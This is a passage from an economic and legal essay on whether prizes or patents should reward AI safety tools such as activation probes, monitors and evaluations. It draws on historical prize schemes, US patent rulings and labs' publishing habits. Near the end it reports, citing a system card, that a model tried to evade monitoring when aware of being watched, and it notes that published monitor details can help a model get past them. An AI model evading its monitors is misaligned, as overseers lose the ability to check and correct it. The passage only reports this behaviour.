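Even accurate usage figures can mislead, because they don't show how much each user values the product. Weyl and Tirole (2012), in *Market Power Screens Willingness-to-Pay*, describe innovations that differ in how many people want them, how much those people would pay and how much the innovations cost to create. Only the inventor knows all three. They compare Netscape and AOL in the 1990s. Netscape, a web browser, had many users but sold for little because it was only slightly better than its rivals. AOL, an internet service, had fewer customers, who valued it more and paid more.

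The table compares the monitoring program, A, with a simpler program, B, that 10,000 companies would use if it were free. Their valuations of B are spread evenly from $0 to $50. The last two rows add an outside benefit of $200, less than the earlier figure, for each company that uses either program.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Users if free | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Value to users if free | $500,000 | $250,000 |
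| Patent profit | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| Outside benefit if free | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total value if free | $700,000 | $2,250,000 |

A prize that paid a fixed amount per user would give B ten times as much as A, though B is worth only half as much to its users. The patent profits are proportional to those values. Weyl and Tirole therefore argue that market power, the ability to charge more for a product than it costs to supply, helps direct money to inventions that people value highly.

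They don't conclude that inventors should be free to charge any price. They consider rewards that depend on q^(1−α) × p^α, where q is the number of users, p is the price and α measures how much the price counts. If α is 0, only the number of users matters, as with a prize based on use. If α is ½, price and quantity count equally, and the inventor charges the same price as a patent holder would. For the monitoring program, the reward is largest when p = α, with p in thousands of dollars. Setting α at 0.25 instead of 0.5 would halve the price from $500 to $250 and cut the deadweight loss by three quarters, from $125,000 to $31,250.

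Weyl and Tirole prove that the best α is always below ½ and, under a fairly weak assumption, above 0. It is closer to ½ when inventions with similar profits differ a lot in quality, and when inventors respond strongly to rewards. They think prizes suit medicines better than software, because clinical trials can measure how much a medicine helps each patient. The value of new software is often unclear until people have had a chance to buy it.

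That reasoning supports something close to a patent for safety software only if the ratio of total benefit to profit doesn't vary systematically between expensive products with few buyers and cheap ones with many. Without the outside benefit, that ratio is 1.5 for both programs at the price a patent holder would charge. With it, the ratio is 1.9 for A and 9.5 for B, because $200 is eight times B's price of $25 but only 40% of A's price of $500. B is now worth about three times as much as A, yet a patent on B still earns half as much.

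Weyl and Tirole acknowledge that their formula overstates the value of market power if cheap, widely used products bring more benefit per dollar of profit. They consider that condition implausible in most markets, but it is quite plausible for safety tools, since a basic monitor in every small company may protect the public better than an excellent one in a few large companies. Prices still reflect how much buyers want a tool, but ranking tools by price may not match their benefit to the public.

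### Will the government pay?

Once an invention exists, a government that promised $3 million for it can offer less, because it no longer has to persuade anybody to invent it. By then the inventor has already paid for the research. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Kremer cites Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, which separates cotton from its seeds. Local carpenters and blacksmiths copied it, and southern juries kept finding reasons to rule against him. In 1802, facing bankruptcy, Whitney sold the South Carolina rights to the state for $50,000. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804. Kremer concludes that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to be bribed into buying useless patents.

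Kremer, like Shavell and van Ypersele, would protect inventors by letting them refuse the government's offer and keep a patent. This works well when the patent is valuable, but it may give the developer of a safety tool little protection. The developer of the monitoring program would accept $300,000 rather than keep a patent worth $250,000, even though the public gains $5 million. Anyone who expected such an offer wouldn't spend $1 million developing the program.

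A binding contract, signed before the research begins, is a better safeguard. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poorer countries with a pneumococcal vaccine at a capped price, and then used contracts to back the promise. *Prizes vs Patents* describes these contracts as a way to stop buyers from forcing down the price once the vaccine existed. Tideman and Mecherikunnel's prize would need similar protection, because it would be paid in instalments and the government might change before the last one. But a court can count vaccine doses much more easily than it can decide how much harm a monitor has prevented.

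The risk of lobbying is a reason to favour patents. John Stuart Mill preferred them in the nineteenth century because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion". Roin (2010), in *Intellectual Property Versus Prizes*, expects politicians to direct prize money to favoured districts and companies to lobby for larger awards. Kremer's auction and Shavell and van Ypersele's sales-based formula would both limit officials' discretion, but neither measures outside benefits. A prize for safety tools would therefore leave more to officials' judgement than a prize for medicines, and large AI companies would have good reason to try to influence those officials.

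Roin's second objection concerns the purpose of prizes. If the government can calculate the right prize, it can also calculate how much to add to a patent holder's profits or take from them. Prizes therefore have no special ability to improve incentives, and the main reason to prefer them is that they lower prices. Roin expects lower prices to matter most for digital products, which cost nothing to copy. The outside benefit makes them even more important. A payment of $4.75 million on top of the patent profit would give the monitoring program's developer the full $5 million reward. But if the price stayed at $500, half the companies would still go without the program, and the public would lose almost $2.4 million.

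### A patent and a prize together

The legal scholar Keith Hylton argues in *A Patent and a Prize* that inventors should keep their patents and also receive a prize roughly equal to the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. The government couldn't confiscate the invention by underpaying for it, because the inventor would never give it up. Hylton also believes this would prevent "looting", meaning excessive payments to patent holders, and would align the inventor's incentives with society's.

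For the monitoring program without outside benefits, the developer would receive $250,000 from sales and a prize of $125,000, for a total of $375,000, which is the program's full value at a price of $500. Shavell and van Ypersele agree that a patent with a reward is better than a patent alone, but find it can be better or worse than a reward alone, because the deadweight loss remains.

Hylton's proposal is much less appealing when a tool has outside benefits. A prize based on buyers' gains would leave out the benefit to the people whom a safety tool mainly protects. Officials could add an estimate of that benefit, but this would give them back the discretion the proposal is meant to avoid. The patent would also still keep half the companies from using the program.

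The government could fix the last problem by paying the patent holder for each user instead of paying a lump sum. If it pays s thousand dollars per user, the developer earns (p + s)(1 − p), which is highest when p = (1 − s)/2. At $1,000 per user, the developer would keep the patent but give the program away, because the payments for extra users would more than replace the lost sales revenue. The government would pay $1 million for a program worth $5 million. A patent therefore needn't prevent free access, though the payments would tempt the developer to report fake users.

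### Who develops the tool afterwards?

*Prices versus Prizes* (Spulber, 2014) argues against replacing patents with government prizes. Spulber acknowledges research support from Qualcomm, a chip company with a large patent-licensing business. The paper argues in part that supporters of prizes count the deadweight loss from patents but ignore the loss from taxes. That is a fair criticism of some of them, but whether it changes the answer depends on the size of each loss. For the monitoring program, a $250,000 prize would cause $75,000 of harm through taxes and avoid a loss of almost $2.4 million.

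Spulber's more interesting argument is that patents remain useful after the invention is made. The price of a patent changes as people learn more about it and as competing inventions appear. Investors use that price to decide what to develop, and other inventors use it to decide which related products to work on. A patent also gives its owner a reason to turn the invention into something people can use. A prize fixed in advance provides neither the changing price nor this incentive. Spulber doesn't object to prizes offered in addition to patents.

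Historical examples partly answer this question. Within months of France buying Daguerre's photographic process, publishers had translated his manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors went on to improve the lenses and chemistry. A patent, by contrast, can hold back development. James Watt refused to license his steam engine patent to Jonathan Hornblower and Richard Trevithick, who had to wait until it expired in 1800 to develop their high-pressure engine.

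But Kremer accepts that a buyout can weaken the original inventor's incentive to keep working on the invention. Drug companies have little incentive to test new uses for medicines that anyone can make. Free access can also favour the wrong technology. The daguerreotype may have beaten William Fox Talbot's rival process partly because Talbot charged high fees.

If most of the benefit of a safety tool goes to people who don't pay for it, its price is a poor guide for investors, so losing that price under a prize would do less harm than in other markets. The need for further work is a stronger objection to prizes, because somebody has to retrain a probe for each new model, and a prize for the original method gives nobody a reason to do it.

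*Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies a similar problem, in which a government wants both a new idea and someone to put it into practice cheaply. The government can't check how hard the inventor worked or see what the later work will cost each company. The best policy relies mainly on the contract for that later work and uses a cash prize only as a supplement. The inventor gets an advantage in competing for the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and a disadvantage otherwise. For a new kind of probe, the government might pay a modest prize for the published method and then favour the inventor when hiring someone to retrain the probe for each new model.

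## What have prizes and patents done for other inventions?

A reward for inventors can affect how much they invent, how many people use their inventions and how much later work builds on them. It can improve one of these without changing the others, and most historical studies measure only one.

### Do prizes lead to more invention?

Some of the best evidence that prizes encourage invention comes from Victorian farm machinery. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) examined the contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its shows between 1839 and 1939. The society announced its prizes a year in advance. Over the century, 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. The judging was strict. Engineers tried out reapers on working farms and measured the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal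 offered for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves because no entry worked well enough. An improved machine won it the next year.

From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a timetable fixed in 1855. This meant it wasn't simply offering prizes for machines that inventors were already busy improving, in which case patents would have risen in prize years anyway. Brunt and colleagues used this period to test whether patents for each type of machine rose when the society offered prizes for it. An additional medal was associated with 8% more patents, a gold medal with 12% to 16% more, and a doubling of the prize money with less than 1% more. Medals seemed to have a larger effect on the better patents, those whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force. These rose by 18% for any medal and 23% for a gold one, though both estimates become too uncertain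 to rely on once the analysis accounts for cash prizes.

These results are tentative, because they come from only 159 combinations of year and machine type, and the society announced just 16 gold medals in the century. Over the full century, prizes had no detectable effect on patents. That is puzzling, because if the society favoured fashionable machinery in the years without rotation, the effect should have looked larger in those years. Rotation may have helped by giving inventors longer notice. But some of the extra patents may have come from inventors protecting machines they were about to show in public, rather than from additional inventions.

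Prizes can also draw inventors away from other useful work. In 2011, Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors were switching to machines due a prize, and concluded that switching couldn't explain the rise in patents. In the published version of the study, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say switching explains part of the rise.

On average, the prize money covered about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and makers complained that even the winners lost money. They entered largely because the society's approval helped them sell machines, and that approval was valuable because the tests were good. The tests cost £2,000 a year, according to an 1878 estimate, while all the cash prizes of the century came to about £13,300 in 1871 prices.

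Khan (2015) is much more critical of prizes in *Inventing Prizes*, a survey of their history in Britain, France and the United States. Britain's Board of Longitude, which offered a reward for a way to find a ship's position at sea, spent about £53,000 on awards and almost as much on salaries and expenses. Nobody officially won its main prize. John Harrison, the clockmaker now credited with solving the problem, waited 47 years for compensation, which came from another source. By 1820, France's main society for encouraging industry had paid out only 41.6% of the prize money it had offered, and many of its prizes had attracted no entries.

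Juries often seem to have chosen badly when they did give awards. Fewer than 40% of the great British inventors in Khan's sample received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of winning one, while training in science or technology made no significant difference. Khan also collected about 20,000 entries from nineteenth-century industrial fairs in American cities. Most of the variation in who won had no clear explanation, and the most significant factor was the exhibitor's wealth.

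This is good evidence against careless judging, but it doesn't show that prizes fail when the judges run proper tests. Khan cites Samuel Sidney, a Victorian critic who thought prizes mostly produced machines "no better than toys" and that even the Royal Agricultural Society had failed to develop truly significant inventions. Yet Brunt and colleagues found that 63% of the inventions on a later list of important farm machinery had appeared in the society's contests, though some of them would probably have existed without the prizes.

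Khan's strongest example is the Royal Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754, which made inventors choose between a prize and a patent. Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal for a small improvement on it. *Prestige and Profit*, a study that matches several thousand of the society's prizes with patent records, reports that inventors of commercially valuable items typically patented them instead of seeking prizes. By 1851 the society was campaigning for stronger patent laws.

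Shavell and van Ypersele's theory of optional rewards predicts much of this, though most of the society's winners were undistinguished. Prizes might work better for safety tools because so much of the tools' benefit goes to outsiders. Khan accepts that prizes may be useful where the gap between private and public benefit is large, as with vaccines and tropical medicines.

### Does free access lead to wider use?

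The precedent for Kremer's buyout plan is France's purchase of the daguerreotype in 1839, but the government bought a secret, not a patent. Khan searched the patent records and found that Daguerre never held a French patent on this or anything else.

Daguerre had tried to sell detailed instructions for his process to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each, but nobody bought them. He then told the French legislature that a patent couldn't protect the process, so it would have to belong to everyone or remain unknown. François Arago, a politician and member of the Academy of Sciences, lobbied for the purchase and helped verify the process for the government. France agreed to pay 6,000 francs a year to Daguerre and 4,000 to his partner, Isidore Niépce, whose late father had done much of the early work.

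The process then spread around the world within months, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Daguerreian Age in France*. Parisian platemakers used more than five and a half tons of silver in one year, and photographers made millions of daguerreotypes before paper photographs replaced them in the 1850s.

England is a rough comparison, because Daguerre patented the process there through an agent, despite having told the French that it couldn't be patented. In March 1840 he offered to sell the patent to the British government, which declined the next day. According to Infoplease's *The Daguerreotype*, the process spread rapidly except in England. Richard Beard, who came to hold the patent for England and Wales, licensed it to other studios and decided which components they could use. Edwards, in *Making a Case*, puts the number of daguerreotypes made in Britain in the tens of thousands.

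The large gap between millions and tens of thousands doesn't measure the effect of the patent, because both totals are rough, they may not cover comparable areas, and demand may have differed. Hundreds of studios also used the process under Beard's control, so the patent didn't shut everyone out. The purchase is not evidence that rewards lead to more invention, because Daguerre had already finished the work. Khan adds that the purchase rewarded political connections and gave nothing to other inventors whose work had gone into the process.

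A government can also widen the use of an invention without ending its maker's exclusive rights. Under the pneumococcal vaccine commitment of 2007, manufacturers kept their rights but accepted a cap on their prices in return for a share of the money donors had pledged. The cap reduces the deadweight loss without anyone having to buy the invention. The scheme's own reviewers, however, found no reliable way to measure how much it achieved. The donors made one offer for one vaccine, so nobody can observe how soon companies would have supplied it without the money, or at what price.

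### Does free access help later inventors?

When Daguerre first demonstrated his process, exposures took so long that he admitted it wasn't yet practical for portraits. Within months of its release, other people had cut exposure times from minutes to seconds. But much of this work went into a process that didn't last. Photographers later turned to printing from negatives, an approach Talbot had used and patented in England.

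The sequencing of the human genome allows a much better comparison. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared genes first sequenced by Celera, a private company, with genes that had always been in the public domain. Celera held rights to each of its genes for up to two years, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced it again. Later scientific research and product development were both 20% to 30% lower for Celera's genes, and the effect persisted after the company had lost its rights.

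Patents on genes don't seem to have done the same damage. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, used records of successful and unsuccessful applications to the US patent office. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would mislead. One of their solutions, which Ouellette (2015) mentions in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*, used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners approve more applications than others, so one gene can be patented while a similar one isn't, because different examiners reviewed them. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

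The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of rights. Celera's control ended once someone else had produced the same data, whereas a gene patent would have remained in force despite the public project's work. Celera's control was therefore closer to a trade secret than to a patent. A patent also includes a public description that other researchers can learn from.

In the American data, patents were associated with more invention in neighbouring counties, including inventions that nobody patented, but prize-winning exhibits at the fairs were not. Khan again explains this by pointing out that visitors could look at a machine without learning how to build it. But Khan also notes that Tom Nicholas, one of the economists behind the agricultural study, found that honorary prizes in Meiji Japan increased patenting and spread technical knowledge.

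The result for gene patents doesn't apply to every field either. In *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg studied patents from across the economy that were challenged at the European Patent Office. Staff shortages there, which were unrelated to the inventions, affected which patents survived. Cancelling a patent led to a sizeable increase in follow-on inventions, mainly where it left other companies much freer to operate.

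Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) found in *Missing Markets for Innovation* that investment in researching and commercialising new uses for existing drugs nearly ceased where exclusive rights became unenforceable. They estimate the value of the missing investment in the trillions of dollars.

The cost of improving on an invention helps explain why the daguerreotype turned out differently. Photographers could experiment with chemicals cheaply and profit by taking better portraits. Testing a drug against a new disease can require an expensive trial, and competitors can use the findings for free. Free access probably helps later inventors most when improvements are cheap or when those who make them can benefit without excluding anyone.

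### What carries over to software?

Software should spread even more easily than the daguerreotype, since users don't have to buy silver plates and copying costs almost nothing. But a developer can keep software secret, as Daguerre did with his process, so abolishing patents wouldn't make it free.

The Royal Society of Arts lost the best candidates for its prizes to the patent system. If a government replaced software patents with prizes, developers could keep their best tools secret, and the government could end up paying for tools they didn't much want to keep to themselves. If Celera is a good guide, that secrecy could harm later research more than leaving the patents in place would.

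A government that persuaded a developer to sell would have to check carefully what the sale included. France believed it was giving Daguerre's process to the whole world, while he was patenting it in England. Similarly, the developer of a monitoring program might publish the code but hold back the labelled prompts needed to train it.

The agricultural medals suggest that recognition can be a cheap reward, but the winners had machines to sell, and about a fifth of them had also patented their inventions. A medal can't increase sales for a developer who gives a tool away, although it might help a small testing firm attract clients. Inventors could get patents as well as the society's prizes, so the society's record can't show what would happen if prizes replaced patents.

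Software can also go out of date before anyone gets much use from it. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that would improve its predictions, and about 27,000 entrants competed. Khan reports that the company got only limited benefit from the winning code, partly because its market had changed by then. A probe could lose its value just as quickly when the next AI model arrives. Fixing a bug in the probe's code may cost as little as adjusting a photographer's chemicals, but retraining the probe is more like running another drug trial.

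## What do AI developers patent, keep secret or publish today?

Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose replacing patents with prizes, but the biggest AI developers seem to patent very few safety tools. If a developer prefers to keep a tool secret, the government would have to pay it enough to disclose the tool. A developer that already planned to publish would do so without a prize.

### What US courts allow

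An inventor in the United States can patent any new and useful process or machine, but the courts make an exception for abstract ideas, which include mathematics. This can make machine learning hard to patent, because most of it is mathematics done by a computer. Even an entirely new invention must pass the two-step test that the Supreme Court set out in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). Judges first decide whether the patent is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they decide whether it contains an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than that idea.

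In *Recentive v. Fox*, decided in April 2025, the Federal Circuit, the court that hears appeals in US patent cases, ruled for the first time on patents that apply established machine learning to a new kind of data, and held them ineligible. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox for infringing four patents on using machine learning to schedule events and television broadcasts. The court held that retraining a model as new data arrived didn't count as an improvement, since that is how machine learning normally works. It limited the ruling to patents that disclose no improvement to the models themselves, in a passage quoted by Crouch (2025) in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*. The Supreme Court refused to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

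In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc*, Judge Dyk (2026) applied the same rule to a university. Rensselaer had been suing Amazon since 2018 over a patent on answering questions typed in ordinary language. The method used case-based reasoning, a kind of AI that learns from records of past queries, and Rensselaer argued that nobody had applied it to language before. The court said this showed only that the idea was new. It also cited an earlier ruling that improving the information in a database is not the same as improving how the database works.

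In July 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled against Dental Monitoring, which had patents on checking orthodontic aligners from patients' photographs. The company pointed out that its model had to be trained on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth. The court regarded that as ordinary machine learning, according to a summary by the law firm Sterne Kessler. The Rensselaer and Dental Monitoring decisions don't bind later panels of judges, but they suggest that the court is applying *Recentive* widely.

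A simple activation probe could easily fail this test. Its developer trains a small, conventional model on labelled prompts, and choosing cyberattacks as the subject would not make the probe eligible. A set of virology questions looks even less likely to pass because it is new content for ordinary software, although the Rensselaer court left open whether unconventional data could ever make a difference. A new probe design that handles long prompts better would have a stronger case because it improves the monitoring itself.

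### A friendlier patent office

The courts have been strict, but the US Patent and Trademark Office has become more welcoming. In January 2019, Google applied for a patent on a method for training a model on several tasks in turn. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* identifies the method as DeepMind's work. Models tend to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The method estimates how much each of the model's learned numbers matters to the earlier task, then limits how much the important ones can change while the model learns the next task.

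An examiner rejected Google's application as obvious. When Google appealed, the patent office's appeal board agreed with the examiner and added its own objection that the method was an abstract mathematical algorithm. In September 2025, eight days after John Squires was confirmed as the office's director, a panel he led threw out the added objection. Its decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, held that the method improves how the model operates, for example by reducing the storage it needs. The decision made AI patents easier to get, but Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* notes that the panel left the rejection for obviousness in place, so the ruling didn't get Google its patent.

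The office made the decision precedential in November, so its examiners and appeal judges have to follow it (USPTO, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). A month later, Kim's *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025) added it to the examiners' manual with immediate effect. Under the revised manual, an application must explain the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and a bare assertion that something works better isn't enough. The patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what its owner controls, must also reflect the improvement.

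The manual's examples of eligible inventions include virus scanning and a system that detects suspicious activity in network traffic. The Federal Circuit had upheld both years earlier, and they are probably the closest precedents for a patent on a new kind of AI monitor. The manual also describes an email filtering patent that failed because its claims didn't contain the steps that were supposed to improve the filter.

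Kim presents the changes as consistent with existing practice, but lawyers noticed a difference. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) describes the patent office as more favourable to machine learning than it had been in years. In December 2025, the office's appeal board reversed a rejection of a modular machine-learning system with defined sets of training data. Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) attributes that decision to *Desjardins*. Six months later, the Federal Circuit decided that specifying the training data did not help Dental Monitoring's case. The inventions were different, but a developer could plausibly get a patent from the office and then lose it in court.

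The patent office can't overrule the Federal Circuit, and IPWatchdog's *Squires' Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) predicted that *Desjardins* would have little effect on lawsuits. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges to the way the Federal Circuit judges computer-related inventions, as Brachmann (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*. Congress could still change the law. A Senate committee was due to examine the proposed Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in July 2026, according to Osenga's (2026) *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*, an opinion piece calling for Congress to act.

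### Catching someone who copies the tool

Even a valid patent is worth little if its owner can't tell who is using the invention. A lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, commenting on *Desjardins*, asked how anyone would detect infringement of a training patent when training happens in private. The use of a patented safety tool is similarly hard to detect, because a company tests and monitors its models on its own computers. When a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the user can't tell whether a probe, a second language model or the chatbot's own training caused the refusal.

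Suppose the monitoring program from the earlier examples is patented and a licence costs $500. A company that copies it without paying has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and a court then makes it pay the $500. Copying therefore costs $100 on average, so all 900 companies that value the program at more than $100 would copy it and none would buy a licence. The developer would have to win 180 lawsuits to collect $90,000, and the legal fees would be far higher than that. If every company respected the patent, the developer would earn $250,000.

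Applying for a patent also makes copying easier, since the inventor has to describe the method publicly. This does the inventor little harm if the product already reveals the method, but a lot if rivals would otherwise have had to work it out themselves.

Safety tools are in one respect easier to trace than training methods, because companies publish accounts of how they test and monitor their models. Google has announced that it runs probes in Gemini, so the owner of a patent on that kind of probe could learn of the use just by reading the announcement. But a few lawsuits based on such disclosures could make companies less willing to describe their safeguards, while standards like STREAM are meant to get them to disclose more.

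### What OpenAI and Anthropic have patented

*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, published in July 2026 by the patent-analysis firm PatentVest, covers all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. It found that OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself, none before the middle of 2022. The other 20 came from buying a chip start-up and a database company. OpenAI often files several overlapping versions of one invention, so the 69 families describe only about 35 distinct inventions.

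None of these patents covers a method of evaluating models, and almost none concerns safety. The closest covers a system that flags sexual, hateful or violent text and material about self-harm. Another covers a system that removes personal data from documents. In that system, a large model learns to distinguish, for example, a name in a news story from a name in a medical record, and a smaller model that is cheaper to run learns to reproduce the large model's classifications.

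A few of OpenAI's product patents include safeguards. One covers an agent that clicks and types on a user's computer, with a check that reads the agent's description of its next action and blocks any that looks dangerous. Another covers a service for making customised versions of ChatGPT, in which a model checks each new version against OpenAI's policies before it goes live. These safeguards are safety tools of a sort, but OpenAI patented them as parts of products it sells.

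Anthropic has about 17 patent families. It originally filed only one of them, for an agent that operates software, and acquired nearly all the others. The oldest date from as early as 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and patent-office records list IBM on them.

PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents the features competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. This fits the fact that infringement is harder to catch when the invention is a training method, which outsiders can't see, than when it is a visible feature, such as how OpenAI's document editor, Canvas, rewrites a sentence. OpenAI filed a patent application for Canvas three days before launching it. PatentVest treats OpenAI and Anthropic as typical of the field, but the pattern doesn't hold for every leading developer. Google had been trying for more than six years to patent the invention in *Desjardins*, which was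 a training method.

The patent counts are also uncertain. The figures for Anthropic come from PatSnap, a commercial database, and PatentVest says the remaining checks include a search of the patent office's ownership records. PatentVest's analysts mostly read the inventors' descriptions rather than the legal claims, so they can say what a patent is about but not how much it would stop a rival from doing.

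The most important limitation is that patent applications stay hidden for about 18 months. In July 2026, only the companies and the patent office could see what the companies had filed since early 2025. If *Desjardins* encouraged developers to seek patents on safety tools, the first of those applications would be published in about March 2027. The evidence shows that OpenAI and Anthropic had little interest in such patents up to the end of 2024, but that may have changed since.

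### What they publish without a prize

OpenAI published reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the most valuable methods to come out of safety research, and did not patent it. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it did much to make chatbots useful. Nobody can patent the basic method now, because an invention has to be new and this one has been public for years.

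*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems less prone to large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a preprint server, then sorted them by subject.

| Subject | Papers |
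|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness, or reliable behaviour on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
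| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Interpretability and evaluations, the subjects closest to safety tools, account for 28 of the 80 papers, or 35%. Human feedback accounts for more papers than either one and has the most obvious commercial use. Interpretability makes money less directly, but Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive results help a company recruit technical staff. They also mention Anthropic's values and history as a possible explanation, because Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers.

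Companies have an interest in evaluations because regulators increasingly ask for them. Delaney and colleagues worry that this could lead a company to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. They therefore want governments and charities to pay for evaluations even if companies already produce plenty of free ones.

The survey is more than two years old and counts only papers, but developers also give away software. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, in May 2024. Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested, simulating its users and the software it uses. Another model then scores the conversations for deception and other worrying behaviour.

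Inspect and Petri both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect, which a government had given away. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to give credit, and followed it with Gemma Scope 2 in 2025.

Companies probably lost few customers by releasing these tools. A rival that runs Petri finds faults in its own model but learns very little about how to build a better version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Gemma Scope works only on models that Google already lets people download. These tools show that companies will publish some good tools for free, but they may be the ones that companies find easiest to give away.

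### What they hold back

Unpublished research is much harder to identify, because a tool that stays secret usually leaves no public record. Delaney and colleagues couldn't count it, so they considered why a company might leave research unpublished. Research can make a model both safer and more capable, in which case publishing it helps competitors and might also help foreign governments. Some projects stay unpublished simply because nobody wants to write a paper.

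Another reason for secrecy is that attackers can learn from published research. Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research to be especially likely to stay secret, since explaining how a defence works can help someone get round it. They see much less of a problem with interpretability. This makes secrecy hard to judge from outside, because a company could be protecting the public from attackers or using them as an excuse to protect its lead.

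In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait before releasing papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. The policy could easily delay publication of a safety method that also improved a model, even though it wasn't aimed at safety research. Six months is a long delay for a tool built for one generation of models, but it is short compared with a patent's normal term of 20 years from filing.

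Companies can also publish part of a tool and keep the rest secret, as Google did with its Gemini probes, or reserve the right to redact what outside testers publish. Anyone who simply counted published papers would class all of this as open research.

### What a prize would compete with

Without a prize, a large AI company would usually keep a safety tool secret or release it for free rather than patent it. It uses most of its safety tools internally, where a patent would be hard to enforce and would reveal to rivals how the tool works. A patent is more attractive when the tool is part of a product, as with OpenAI's moderation system. Otherwise, the company is likely to publish tools that help it recruit or improve its reputation, and to keep secret those that give it an advantage over competitors or would help attackers.

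A start-up that sells monitoring software has more use for a patent. Its competitors have to advertise what their products do, which makes copying easier to spot, and the rulings on virus scanning and network monitoring give it some chance of winning in court. Even so, it could keep its code secret by running the software on its own servers and selling access to the results. Secrecy costs less than a patent and doesn't depend on future Federal Circuit rulings.

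Firms that write tests for AI models rely on secrecy more than anyone. A patent on a set of questions would probably be invalid, and any questions included in the application would eventually become public. Developers could then train their models on the answers. A prize that required publication would expose the questions too, so it would have to compensate the firm for losing the test as well as for writing it.

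University researchers mostly publish, because their careers depend on it. Their universities sometimes seek patents, but Rensselaer spent nearly eight years suing Amazon over patents and got nothing. Government institutes and non-profits have the least reason to keep tools secret, unless publication would help attackers or spoil a test. They tend to lack the money to build the tools, and a prize paid afterwards can't fund that work.

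Abolishing patents on safety tools would therefore take little away from the biggest developers and make very few more tools free to use. To get a tool that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would otherwise keep secret, the government would have to offer more than the company gains by keeping it from its rivals. The $250,000 patent profit in the earlier examples doesn't measure that gain, and only the company knows how large it is.

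## Which parts of a safety tool can everyone use at once?

Tideman and Mecherikunnel ask whether each asset does more good when only some people may use it. An ore deposit does, but an invention doesn't. The answer varies across the parts of a safety tool, which are its idea, code, test questions, trained components and access to model weights. A government that paid for a safety tool would therefore have to decide what to do with each part.

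### Ideas and code

Ideas are the easiest case. The formula for a probe is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once, so free access is best and the scheme would treat the formula as intellectual property.

Monitors are a partial exception, because publishing how one works can help people, or the model itself, get past it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some cases in which the model tried to evade monitoring simply because it was aware of being monitored, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. But if outsiders can't study a monitor, attackers may be the first to find its faults. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method and keep the details of monitors in use private, as Google did with its Gemini probes.

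Code is just as easy to share, but it doesn't last as well. A program that sends test questions to a model stops working when the company changes how outsiders connect to that model. Somebody also has to fix bugs, close security holes and answer users' questions. A single prize paid on publication gives nobody a reason to do this work.

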